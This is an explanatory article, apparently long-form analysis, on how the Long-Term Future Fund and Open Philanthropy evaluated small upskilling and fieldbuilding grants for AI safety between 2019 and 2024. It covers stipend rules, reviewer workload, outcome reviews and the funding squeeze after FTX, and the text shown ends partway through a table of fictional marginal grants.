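# How funders have judged grants for AI safety training and fieldbuilding

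## The first small grants and the case for them, up to 2021

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The field is young and has few jobs, and most people who want to enter it first need to learn machine learning, the field's literature or how to do research. Since about 2019 a few philanthropic funders have paid for that learning, and two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy, have explained their reasoning in public at some length. The LTFF distributes donations, mostly as small grants to individuals and new projects. It belongs to EA Funds, a set of donor funds that grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of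 AI safety.

Grantmakers use "fieldbuilding" to mean spending that adds people, skills, contacts or institutions to a field instead of paying for its research directly. Open Philanthropy calls its fieldbuilding grants "capacity building". Upskilling grants are among the smallest fieldbuilding grants. Each pays one person a few months' stipend, or a course fee, to learn the skills for AI safety work. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave one applicant $23,000 to spend a year "leveling up" technical skills. Some stipends were much smaller. The report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the LTFF's grants from the second half of 2021 lists $2,230 for someone working on biological risks to spend six weeks studying data science and forecasting on their own.

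The same 2021 list includes $305,000 for a training programme, the PIBBSS Fellowship, which matched people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors for 10 to 12 weeks in the summer. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it for the fund, relied mainly on the quality of the mentors who wanted to take part. He did not have to judge the students, because the organisers would choose and teach them, whereas with an upskilling grant the funder picks the person and there may be no teacher. Asya Bergal, who became the LTFF's chair in February 2021, later put another training programme, MATS, on a short list of the fund's standout grants in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). MATS, which began as SERI MATS, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

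### Why pay someone who has no job in the field

Much of the case for small grants comes from answers that managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave during a four-day public question session in December 2020. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, thought that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still giving new staff adequate mentorship. He also said employers were right to be cautious about hiring, because firing people hurts morale, and internships and probation periods take up supervisors' time. Employers therefore tend to pass over applicants who might turn out to be either excellent or bad hires. A grant gives such applicants time to produce work that an employer can assess. Gleave called this "bridge" funding and expected the need for it to fade. His median guess was that organisations' growth would overtake the supply of new people within three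 to seven years.

Few other funders were making grants of this size. Oliver Habryka, another manager, pointed out in the Long-Term Future Fund's session that Open Philanthropy very rarely gave less than about $300,000, and that many private donors disliked giving to individuals because such gifts were not tax-deductible.

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million, by Bergal's count. That is about one application in six, with an average grant of roughly $38,000. Five volunteers with other jobs made the decisions: Matt Wage, who chaired the fund, Helen Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal. When they joined, Gleave was a PhD candidate at Berkeley and Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, according to the fund's *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020). Bergal later estimated that managers usually spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. A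 steep rise in applications soon strained this arrangement.

### Gleave's price for an hour

A PhD student in machine learning at Oxford, living on a stipend equivalent to about $21,000 a year, asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to pay for home-office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner, to get more work done in the last two years of the degree. The LTFF gave $41,869. Gleave, a fund manager, explained why in *May 2021* (2021), a payout report on 27 grants. His explanation is the best account of what a manager thought a small grant was worth, and it also sets out how he valued such grants in general.

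Gleave started from a grant of $20,000 a year and guessed that it would buy between 2 and 8 extra hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week working year, that is 100 to 400 hours, at a cost of $50 to $200 each. He said he would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time, would weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200 but feel unsure. On these figures, the grant is worth making if it frees up about four hours a week, and doubtful if it frees up only two.

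Gleave gave no data for the 2-to-8-hour range, and wrote that the price he would pay could easily be four times higher or lower for a particular candidate. If his limit is normally $100, it rises to $400 for a strong candidate, and the grant is good value even if it buys only two hours a week. For a weak candidate it falls to $25, and the grant is too expensive even if it buys eight. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the reviewer's opinion of the candidate.

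The calculation also fits upskilling grants less well than the Oxford student's grant it was made for. The student was already producing research, while someone retraining is still studying, which is useful only later and only if they stay in the field. Even so, Gleave saw about a 25% chance that the student would not move into directly relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. If one grant in four produces nothing, each useful hour costs about $133 rather than $100. The risk may well be higher for a beginner with no track record, though Gleave did not estimate it.

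### Ten strong researchers or eleven ordinary ones

In the same write-up, Gleave said he would pay slightly more for the time of people already in the field than for the time of new people. He would rather have 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than 11 who each produce 1 unit, though both groups produce 11 units in total. One reason was that coordinating with each added person takes more communication. He gave no formula, but ten people form 45 pairs who may need to keep up with each other's work, and eleven form 55. His other reason was that a field's reputation depends partly on the average standing of its members and affects who wants to join next.

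Gleave's comparison is awkward for a fund that pays newcomers to retrain. But Gleave held total output equal and did not say how much extra output from newcomers would outweigh the costs. The comparison is also incomplete because it leaves out growth, and a newcomer who produces half a unit this year may produce two a year five years from now.

Bergal had a similar worry about quality. In the comments on her March 2021 post, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, she argued that low-quality work dilutes a field and attracts more of the same. A commenter called xccf replied that academic reviewers have more time and expertise than the LTFF's managers, yet still rejected dozens of papers that later won Nobel Prizes, so a fund that screens for what looks good now will screen out mavericks. The commenter would have funded anyone above a certain level of talent. Bergal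 answered that bad papers do little harm to an established field but can damage a new one, because clever outsiders glance at the existing work, decide it is amateurish and leave. Her example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, which has never won scientific respect. The example is weak because cryonics has had bigger problems than amateurish papers. She conceded that most weak grants would not cripple a field, and said that the fund gave weight to a single manager's strong enthusiasm, which leaves some room for mavericks.

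In the same exchange, xccf asked whether the many rejected applicants should earn money to donate instead of doing direct work. Bergal replied that perhaps some should, but that many could do useful work if somebody had the time to direct them. She saw mentorship as the bottleneck and did not think the LTFF could supply it.

### Who applies, and who works alone

For Gleave, a big reason to hesitate over funding PhDs was adverse selection, the tendency of an open fund to receive applicants whom better-informed funders have already turned down. Governments, universities and supervisors' own research grants all support doctoral students, he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) report, so the strongest candidates seldom need the LTFF. The remedy was to find out why an applicant had no other funding. The fund gave $250,000 to one prospective student who, as a non-UK citizen after Brexit,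 was ineligible for most British funding, and who ended up with five offers. The student's lack of other funding was therefore almost no evidence about their ability. Even with good applicants, Gleave suspected, paying for a PhD had usually helped someone start sooner without changing where they ended up.

For people who want to retrain, the comparable signal is rejection by employers. Linda Linsefors, who put questions to the Long-Term Future Fund's managers in a December 2020 session, argued that this signal was weak. AI safety organisations had so few openings, she said, that failing to get one was poor evidence that a person could not have done the job. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one of her reasons for being excited about funding independent work, without claiming that people do better research on their own.

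Gleave largely accepted the point about competition, having seen extremely talented people fail to get PhD places that he was sure they would have won a few years earlier. But he did not conclude that many people should work alone for years. Organisations provide structure and mentors, and if they were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had themselves had no AI safety mentors. This is true, but those founders had succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how the average unsupervised researcher does.

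A $60,000 grant in the May 2021 report is an example of what Gleave wanted in practice. It funded a year of independent research by a computer scientist who was changing fields. The applicant already had a PhD, received about an hour a week of informal mentorship from Hubinger, and meant to join an organisation but had struggled to find a post during the pandemic. Few beginners asking for a first stipend could have pointed to similar qualifications and support.

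Bergal later worried about larger grants. Late in 2021 the LTFF granted $250,000 for a four-year undergraduate degree in biology in California, to a student from Belgium who hoped to reduce biological risks. She thought that a good university raises a person's expected impact, and the student had a positive reference from a researcher in the area. But she wrote in her report with colleagues that paying for undergraduate degrees seemed unusually likely to attract people who pretend to be interested in the cause. This differs from adverse selection, because someone who pretends may be very able and have plenty of other options. A free degree is worth having whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk. Six weeks of living costs for studying statistics is much less tempting, which is one advantage of keeping upskilling grants small.

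### What became of the early grantees

All of these arguments look forward. In June 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere looked back, at grants from the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, describes a deliberately quick method. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums that the community uses, LessWrong and the EA Forum, followed up on a few of them, and gave each grant a verdict. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The other 23 came out like this:

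| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% by number and about 40% by money. Sempere spoke of a 30 to 40% success rate, which he found disappointing at a gut level but thought might be about right for a fund that makes risky bets in the hope of a few big successes. The rate by number could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how many of the six grants with little information succeeded. Those six also received more than a third of the money. Sempere at first treated a lack of information as a sign of failure, but changed his mind after he followed up on some grantees and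 found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The lack of written forecasts weakens the verdicts more than the missing data does. The LTFF had not recorded what it expected from its grants, so there was no fixed standard for rating a result "as expected". Habryka explained that a useful set of forecasts for his own project, LessWrong, took him 5 to 10 hours to produce, far too long to repeat for dozens of small grants. One outsider therefore judged the results against his own reading of what the managers had hoped for. He had no rejected applicants to compare them with, so he could not say what the grantees would have done without the money.

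The published table also does not separate retraining from everything else. One of the two grants that Sempere described in full went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere marked the grant as a success, though he admitted that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which he could not tell. He also observed that grantees with past experience of what they proposed to do seemed to do significantly better. Upskilling grants, almost by definition, go to people without that experience. With 23 cases this is only a hint, but it is consistent with Gleave's caution about people with no track record.

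### Open Philanthropy asks for larger projects

The month after Sempere's review, Open Philanthropy sought proposals for larger fieldbuilding projects. Bergal, who by then worked there as well as chairing the LTFF, wrote the announcement with her colleague Claire Zabel. *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, 2021) invited proposals for summer schools, scholarships, workshops and other programmes for promising people aged 15 to 25, and for books, podcasts, videos and online courses that would spread the relevant ideas. AI safety was one topic among several, and one hypothetical example was a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates. Bergal and Zabel hoped for programmes that might reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year. They welcomed proposals with annual budgets in the millions of dollars and offered to pay some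 applicants for three months to develop a plan. When asked how much money was available, Bergal said there was no set maximum, because she expected to run out of promising applications before she ran out of money.

Their main evidence was a survey of about 200 people whom Open Philanthropy's advisers had selected for their potential to do good work on the long-term future. Most had recently changed careers in a direction the funder approved of. On average, they had first encountered effective altruism or similar ideas at age 20 and thought 16 would have been best. When they listed what had most increased their expected impact, they named effective altruism groups more often than anything else. On one measure, university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of those groups' effect.

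A survey like this includes only people for whom outreach worked, and leaves out anyone who attended a student group for a term and then stopped going. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people a programme must reach to gain one researcher, or how much money that takes. According to the announcement, some high-school outreach projects had reported less success, but Bergal and Zabel set those results aside, arguing that the projects had been less targeted than the ones they wanted.

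Gleave had also expressed a concern about scale. When asked in December 2020 what he did not want to fund, he named movement building that increases quantity at the expense of quality or diversity. Bergal and Zabel sought both scale and quality. They asked for highly selective programmes and advised newcomers to begin with a small pilot and improve it before expanding. They also recognised that applicants might feign interest. One of their examples was a $20,000 scholarship, and they suggested essays and interviews to find applicants who cared about more than the money.

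About a year later, Open Philanthropy reported 93 applications and more than $5 million in grants, nearly four times what the LTFF gave in all of 2020. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* and a separate programme for work on the risks of transformative AI have since replaced the request.

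## More applications than reviewers could handle, 2022–2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which Bergal still chaired, was short of reviewers' time, whereas she had expected Open Philanthropy to run short of promising applications. The LTFF received about 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to its report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. By Bergal's count, it received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. That is four times as many applications and nearly eight times as many grants as in 2020.

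Bergal had caused some of this growth herself by replacing three fixed application rounds a year with rolling applications. She thought the change had brought in good projects that other funders would never have seen. In November 2022, the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors to AI safety, led to more applications and made each decision matter more.

The extra applicants do not seem to have been much weaker. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reported an acceptance rate of 54% for late 2021, excluding applications that managers rejected at a glance. From January 2022 to April 2023, the same rate was 50%. It may have held up because the new applicants were about as good, or because money was plentiful for most of 2022 and busy managers were lenient. Including the quick rejections, the rate for the later period was 37.4%, which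 implies that managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full review.

### What the stipends paid for

The same report lists dozens of grants to people who were learning or changing fields. Several were for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. These five give an idea of the range:

| Purpose | Length | Grant | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
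| Learn technical AI safety and test personal fit | 3 months | $1,000 | $333 |
| Move from PhD-level mathematics to AI safety | 3 months | $5,300 | $1,767 |
| Move into technical alignment research | 12 months | $25,000 | $2,083 |
| Work through a curriculum and do a project | 6 months | $65,000 | $10,833 |
| Prepare for a job in alignment | 12 months | $110,000 | $9,167 |

The most expensive month cost more than thirty times as much as the cheapest. The $1,000 grant in July 2022 worked as a cheap trial, and its recipient got another $5,000 the following February for three months of work on an experiment that Hubinger had proposed.

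Much of the spread probably comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's rule for stipends. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds and was for a long time its only full-time employee, described the rule in an appendix to the fund's report. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and took 70% of that. If the request was close to this figure, the fund paid the amount requested. If it was far off, the manager considered changing it, but was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so an applicant who asked for very little could receive very little.

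Habryka used the same figure because he wanted a fairly objective standard, so that applicants could work out what to ask for without a long exchange of emails. He thought able people would stay in industry if stipends were too low, and that stipends that were too high would attract people who wanted a comfortable income with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should cut stipends and accept losing some talent, but he had not made up his mind.

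Managers applied the rule flexibly. One guest manager explained that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount. The rule was harder to apply to PhD students, because in many technical fields 70% of an industry salary is far above a normal stipend, and paying it would break with academic custom. But paying the customary stipend would leave students worse off than other grantees, even where the students' work was more valuable.

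The weakness of the rule for upskilling grants is that it bases the amount on the income the applicant gives up. A software engineer's salary is decent evidence of engineering skill, but much weaker evidence that the engineer will be good at safety research. Over a 2,000-hour year, the $110,000 grant comes to $55 an hour. That is close to Gleave's $50 for a junior researcher, but the grant pays for hours spent partly or wholly on study.

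### One manager and the chair

When Bergal announced in August 2023 that she would step down, she wrote that the fund's structure did not suit its workload. Most managers were still part-time, nobody formally managed them, and she found it hard to count on anyone, including herself, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse, because managers could no longer set aside a busy period for each round and instead had a separate deadline for every applicant. Gleave, Hubinger and Becca Kagan had all joined as permanent managers and then left, mostly because they wanted to put their other work first.

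By then a single manager evaluated most applications, and Bergal then reviewed them. The time she spent on each was roughly inversely proportional to how long the evaluator had been at the fund, so every departure added to her work. She had also agreed with her employer, Open Philanthropy, to limit her hours at the LTFF. The managers had largely stopped discussing grants with each other, and she said the fund had become a "solitary grantmaking machine".

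*Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question thread hosted by Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, also describes the process. According to one answer, two or three people usually evaluated each grant, with more for large or borderline grants. According to another, as in Bergal's account, one manager and the chair handled the vast majority. The two answers are compatible if the first counted the chair and the typical number was closer to two than three.

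The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which Bergal called very unstable, and it was higher than the median because of a small number of very long waits. The LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. One person who applied in late April 2023 reported sending two emails over four months without a reply.

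A commenter in Zhang's thread argued that a fund with these problems should not be the community's alternative to Open Philanthropy. Zhang called the criticism very fair, but Parikh did not, because he had heard similar complaints about other funders and doubted that anyone had the figures to rank them. A participant with charity fundraising experience guessed that 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months. That may be true, but two months is often too long for someone deciding whether to leave a job for a six-month stipend, even though a university department can usually wait that long for a grant.

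The public write-ups also became less detailed. Bergal had stopped requiring managers to explain their grants in detail, and the fund published a database of one-line entries instead. It also let grantees opt out of public reporting, and 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, did so. She defended both changes because she cared more about making good grants than about contributing to public knowledge. The changes make upskilling grants much harder to understand. The Long-Term Future Fund's report has 15 longer write-ups, none about a stipend for learning, and these two years produced nothing comparable to Gleave's 2021 explanation of how he priced an hour.

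An outside assessment reached similar conclusions. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and advises them where, recommended the LTFF to donors, citing its strong applicants and good basic selection process. It criticised the fund's slow replies and the quantity and quality of its recorded reasoning, and attributed both problems mainly to staff capacity that had not kept up with applications. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days, including planning, on each funder or charity evaluator.

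### About three hours per application

Habryka estimated in the September 2023 thread that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He did not convert this into hours. If a full-time year is 50 weeks of 40 hours and staff spend all of it on applications, they have 3,000 hours a year. That is roughly 3.4 hours per application at 878 applications a year, or 2.8 hours at 90 a month.

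Managers also had to raise money, recruit and write reports. If that work took a third of their time, they had 2.3 hours per application rather than 3.4. If they instead spent all their time on applications, but none on the quarter they rejected at a glance, they had about 4.6 hours for each of the rest. In 2020, five managers working 3 to 10 hours a week would have had roughly 3.5 to 12 hours per application.

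About three hours had to cover reading the application, questioning the applicant, calling referees, the chair's second look and the reply. That is plenty for a $1,000 grant, but not much for a $110,000 grant to someone without a research record. One manager recalled that the charity handling the LTFF's payments preferred the fund not to make grants below about $2,000, because of the administrative cost.

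Habryka gave his estimate to explain why Open Philanthropy could not just take over the LTFF's applicants. He first estimated that Open Philanthropy made 50 to 100 grants a year with 3 or 4 staff, or about 20 grants per person, compared with 167 at the LTFF. Another participant objected that the grant and staff numbers both looked far too low. Habryka replied that he had forgotten about half the team, and changed his guess to 350 to 450 grants with 7 or 8 full-time staff for the community-building team alone, or about 53 grants per person. By that revised guess, the LTFF made roughly three times as many grants per person as Open Philanthropy, down from eight times in his first estimate.

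He also agreed that Open Philanthropy's grants were vastly larger, which explains some of the remaining difference. In an update on the same team, Open Philanthropy (2022) reported that it committed about $60 million in 2021, when the team had around four members. That is about $15 million per person, compared with about $6 million at the LTFF in 2022–23. So Open Philanthropy committed more money per staff member, although the LTFF made more grants per staff member. Neither figure measures how well the funders chose their grants. Open Philanthropy also predicted that the team could double its giving several more times if it hired more strong grantmakers, but Coefficient Giving was still short of them in 2026.

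Habryka expected that if the LTFF's applicants had all turned to Open Philanthropy, they would have waited many months or quickly been told to go back to the LTFF. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and said that one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants.

Habryka endorsed a "somewhat modest but not huge amount of funding" for the LTFF. He wrote that it had too few staff and replied too slowly to use a large sum well. This seems right, because a modest sum would cover the good applications that the fund had already reviewed but could not afford. Further grants would need reviewers' time as well as money.

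### Would less expert managers help?

A former manager, replying to Bergal's announcement, argued that the LTFF should hire people with more time and less expertise. On this account, busy experts rely on their own networks and other people's impressions, which gives applicants they already know a large advantage. They also fund individuals instead of new organisations with big budgets, because those organisations take longest to assess. If this is right, part of the LTFF's preference for small personal grants came from its shortage of time rather than from a judgement that such grants were best.

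Bergal's experience suggested otherwise. Evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject excellent applications or missed serious risks. She could not tell from a summary whether to trust it, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself, and the new manager took more of her time than they saved. She was fairly confident that less expert managers would make worse grants, but she did not know how much worse, or whether faster replies would make up for it.

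As a compromise, a commenter proposed training junior staff mainly to spot ways a grant could do harm. They would approve low-risk grants alone and leave only the risky ones to a senior manager. Upskilling grants look well suited to this, since a few months of study by one person can seldom do much harm. The main risk is wasted money, which a fund could limit by starting people on small grants. After trying managers he was less excited about, Parikh was less keen to hire more people near the threshold but keener to create junior posts with proper management.

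By the spring of 2024, Zhang had joined the fund full-time and Parikh was its interim chair. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 825 applications over those 11 months, or 75 a month, slightly fewer than in early 2023. The fund accepted 159 of them.

### Handing the choice to a programme

The LTFF could also save reviewers' time by funding programmes that chose their own participants, as it had with the PIBBSS Fellowship. In June 2022 it granted $316,000 to MATS for an eight-week session in Berkeley. Bergal originally evaluated the grant, and Parikh later wrote it up. Seven mentors, including Hubinger, worked with the participants in a shared office.

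The MATS grant was about nine times the size of the fund's average grant. To make nine average grants at the 2022–23 approval rate, managers would have reviewed around 30 applications, which at 3.4 hours each would have taken about 100 hours. Even a very careful review of MATS would have taken less time. By the end of the eight weeks, the programme's staff and mentors also knew more about the participants than any fund manager could learn in a few hours of review.

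Parikh thought MATS was vital. When it began, junior researchers had few ways to try alignment work, and many found mentors through cold emails or chance meetings at conferences. The programme had many more qualified applicants than places, and the vast majority of participants reported a good experience. But he was puzzled that more research organisations did not run larger internships. He guessed that MATS did this better than an organisation running its first small programme would, partly because it often arranged housing and worked to build a community around the participants.

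His main reservation was about what happened after the programme. An intern at an organisation may move into a job there, with a manager, but MATS offered fewer routes like that. Many participants went on to independent projects with LTFF grants, or carried on with the same mentor. Seven grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's list are explicitly for people to continue after MATS or in an extension of it, and they total $461,480, more than the original grant. Some of those people may have attended other sessions, so the total can't be attributed to a single cohort. Still, within a few months the fund had to take back much of the reviewing it had handed over. The second batch was easier to judge, because the applicants now had some work to show and a mentor who could vouch for them. One team that received $167,480 had no established research record, but it had started a replication during MATS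 and had strong references from two researchers.

### The study of results that managers promised

After the April 2023 report, a reader asked what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager answered that the LTFF had no public data on this. Light internal checks suggested that the grants were often useful and that people frequently moved into valuable work soon afterwards, sometimes in a different area from the one they had studied. The fund was working on retrospective evaluations, with a particular focus on upskilling, and hoped to share data in a few months. It wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluations to reduce bias.

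The manager also said there was hardly any long-term data, because the fund had been making such grants for only one or two years. The reader pointed to a $10,000 grant from early 2019 for someone learning AI techniques before a PhD. The manager admitted the mistake, explained that the fund had only recently begun making many of these grants, and promised to mention the early ones to the people doing the evaluations.

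The study does not appear to have been published. Zhang and colleagues list nine pieces the fund's managers had written since the previous report, including posts on marginal grants, fundraising and adverse selection, but none covers the results of upskilling grants. Zhang and colleagues do describe the results of some individual grants. For instance, a $1,500 grant for computing costs on someone's first technical AI safety project led to a published paper and benchmark. Zhang warned that the highlighted grants were probably not typical.

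Training programmes have been better at reporting what happened to the people they supported. In a MATS survey of its alumni, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. MATS also named three alumni who were working on making AI more capable, which safety funders do not aim to support. Alumni who were doing well may have been more likely to respond, and many might have found jobs without the programme. Still, the LTFF never published even this much about the people it paid to study alone.

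The closest substitute is an informal count that a commenter posted on the EA Forum after spending at most 20 minutes on it. Of about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF, at least 14 were by then doing clearly relevant work, and the commenter could not quickly find out about the other four. The count did not include rejected applicants for comparison, and another commenter replied that the LTFF's grantees were the most persistent and accomplished of those who applied. Such people might well have found a way into the field without a grant.

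## The funding shortage after FTX and the higher bar, 2022–2024

For most of 2022, people who wanted to work on AI safety could apply to a large new funder, the FTX Future Fund. It opened early that year with money from the founders of the FTX exchange and planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022). The smaller figure is eleven times what the LTFF granted in the year to March 2023. When FTX failed in November 2022, the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Its grantees then also had to look for money elsewhere.

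In 2022 Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF manager, had a day job looking for good "longtermist megaprojects", which were projects big enough to absorb a very large donation and meant to improve the long-term future, mostly by preventing catastrophes. By September 2023 Zhang was telling rejected applicants that money was scarce again and that they might consider earning some to donate.

### Open Philanthropy ranks its past grants

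Open Philanthropy responded to FTX's collapse by pausing most new commitments for AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote that it would have to raise its bar because it now had many more projects to choose between. Its capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and the number of people seeking grants had already been growing. He expected the pause to last about a month. During that time, Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and still make some urgent grants, especially small ones, that looked very likely to clear the higher bar. It also invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply, and said in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it would judge them by the same standard as other applicants.

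One commenter on Karnofsky's post thought Open Philanthropy could save time by asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since the staff had already vetted them. The commenter also argued that an extra dollar should now achieve more than usual, because the people and ideas were all still there and only the money had gone. Another commenter, replying to similar arguments, said that some of the projects that had lost their funding did not deserve to continue, and suggested three months of exit funding for their staff.

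To find the new bar, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. In January 2023 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and grants in tier 5 under certain conditions. Grants in tier 4 or better made up about 40% of the money in the past grants, and those in tier 5 or better about 70%. His point estimate was that 55% would pass the new bar.

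One condition for tier 5 was that the grant should not take much time to investigate. This probably counted against small grants to unknown people, because a grantmaker needs a few hours to vet a stranger for either a $5,000 or a $50,000 stipend.

Karnofsky based the cut-off on the budget. He calculated that, at a real investment return of 5%, spending 8% of the capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in about 50. He picked a tier that kept spending sustainable with some room to grow. In theory he would have preferred to estimate each grant's value per dollar and compare it with the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. But he had tried this and seen others try, and the results had never persuaded him to depart from his informal judgement. He did not think the other 45% of past grants were bad, and he expected total longtermist spending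 to stay level or rise, though more people were competing for it.

Outsiders could not tell where the bar was, because Karnofsky defined it using particular grants that his staff knew. In the comments, someone who helped start charities said this uncertainty made their organisation more hesitant to found longtermist projects. Several grantees offered to let their own tiers be published, but one withdrew the offer after deciding that readers would misinterpret the numbers.

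### One month of reserves

The LTFF also raised its bar at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new one (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). This figure is not directly comparable to Open Philanthropy's 45%, which is a share of dollars rather than of grants.

Then the LTFF began to run out of cash. It was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,871 left. Managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new, higher bar. Bergal expected the fund to make several of these grants once it had raised more money, but an applicant who planned to leave a job could not count on that.

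The shortage came just as the LTFF and Open Philanthropy were separating. Bergal worked for both, and her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Parikh. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 to 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. After the Future Fund closed, both sides wanted a second, clearly independent funder, so that small projects would depend less on Open Philanthropy and feel freer to disagree with it. In EA Funds' August 2023 announcement, Parikh said that some fund managers had been giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker thought necessary. Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation from any problems at the LTFF.

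Bergal would therefore step down, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million. Although two-thirds of the matched money came from Open Philanthropy, a larger share than in 2022, how much it gave now depended on what other donors thought of the LTFF. Under the fixed grants, an extra dollar from a donor might have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Zabel warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement.

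Parikh expected $720,000 in donations over the six months, or $2.16 million after matching. The fund wanted to grant $6 million, so he asked donors for another $1.27 million and assumed that Open Philanthropy would match all of it. That would have required $3.98 million in matching funds, which is over the cap. In the next appeal, Zhang (2023) allowed for the cap and some running costs, and asked for about $2 million. In the same post, Habryka called the next $430,000 of donations, or $1.3 million after matching, one of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many MATS participants had just applied for money to continue their research, and their applications were urgent and better than usual.

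By 13 September the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the fund, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months. Donors had used up the match by 21 December. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level by the spring of 2024.

In 2021 and 2022 the LTFF tried to keep its funding bar level with Open Philanthropy's. Zhang thought that by the summer of 2023 the LTFF's bar was noticeably higher, purely because it lacked cash. If he was right, the LTFF was rejecting applicants who were stronger than some of those Open Philanthropy was funding. Few of them could easily apply to Open Philanthropy instead, because it had no open call for technical AI safety research at the time.

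### How an application scored 2.9

Unlike Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tried to show donors which grants were near its bar. In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh wrote the fund's post on marginal grants, those whose approval would depend on a small change in funding. Each application went to one manager, the "principal investigator", who examined it and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average exceeded the bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9.

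When scores are averaged, one enthusiastic manager can get a grant approved. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0 and pass a bar of 2.9, while three scores of 2.8 fail. This was consistent with the fund's existing practice of giving weight to a single manager's enthusiasm. In one such case, managers voted to approve a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for newcomers to AI safety. The grant's investigator strongly supported it, but two managers who had looked closely were not convinced that it met the bar, and some worried that newcomers would find the websites unimpressive and think less of the field.

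For the August post, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top, to see how far down the list a given budget would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional examples. These four involve training or an early career:

| Six-month budget | Bar | Fictional grant | Amount |
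|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A physics PhD student moves into AI safety, 4 months | $7,500 |
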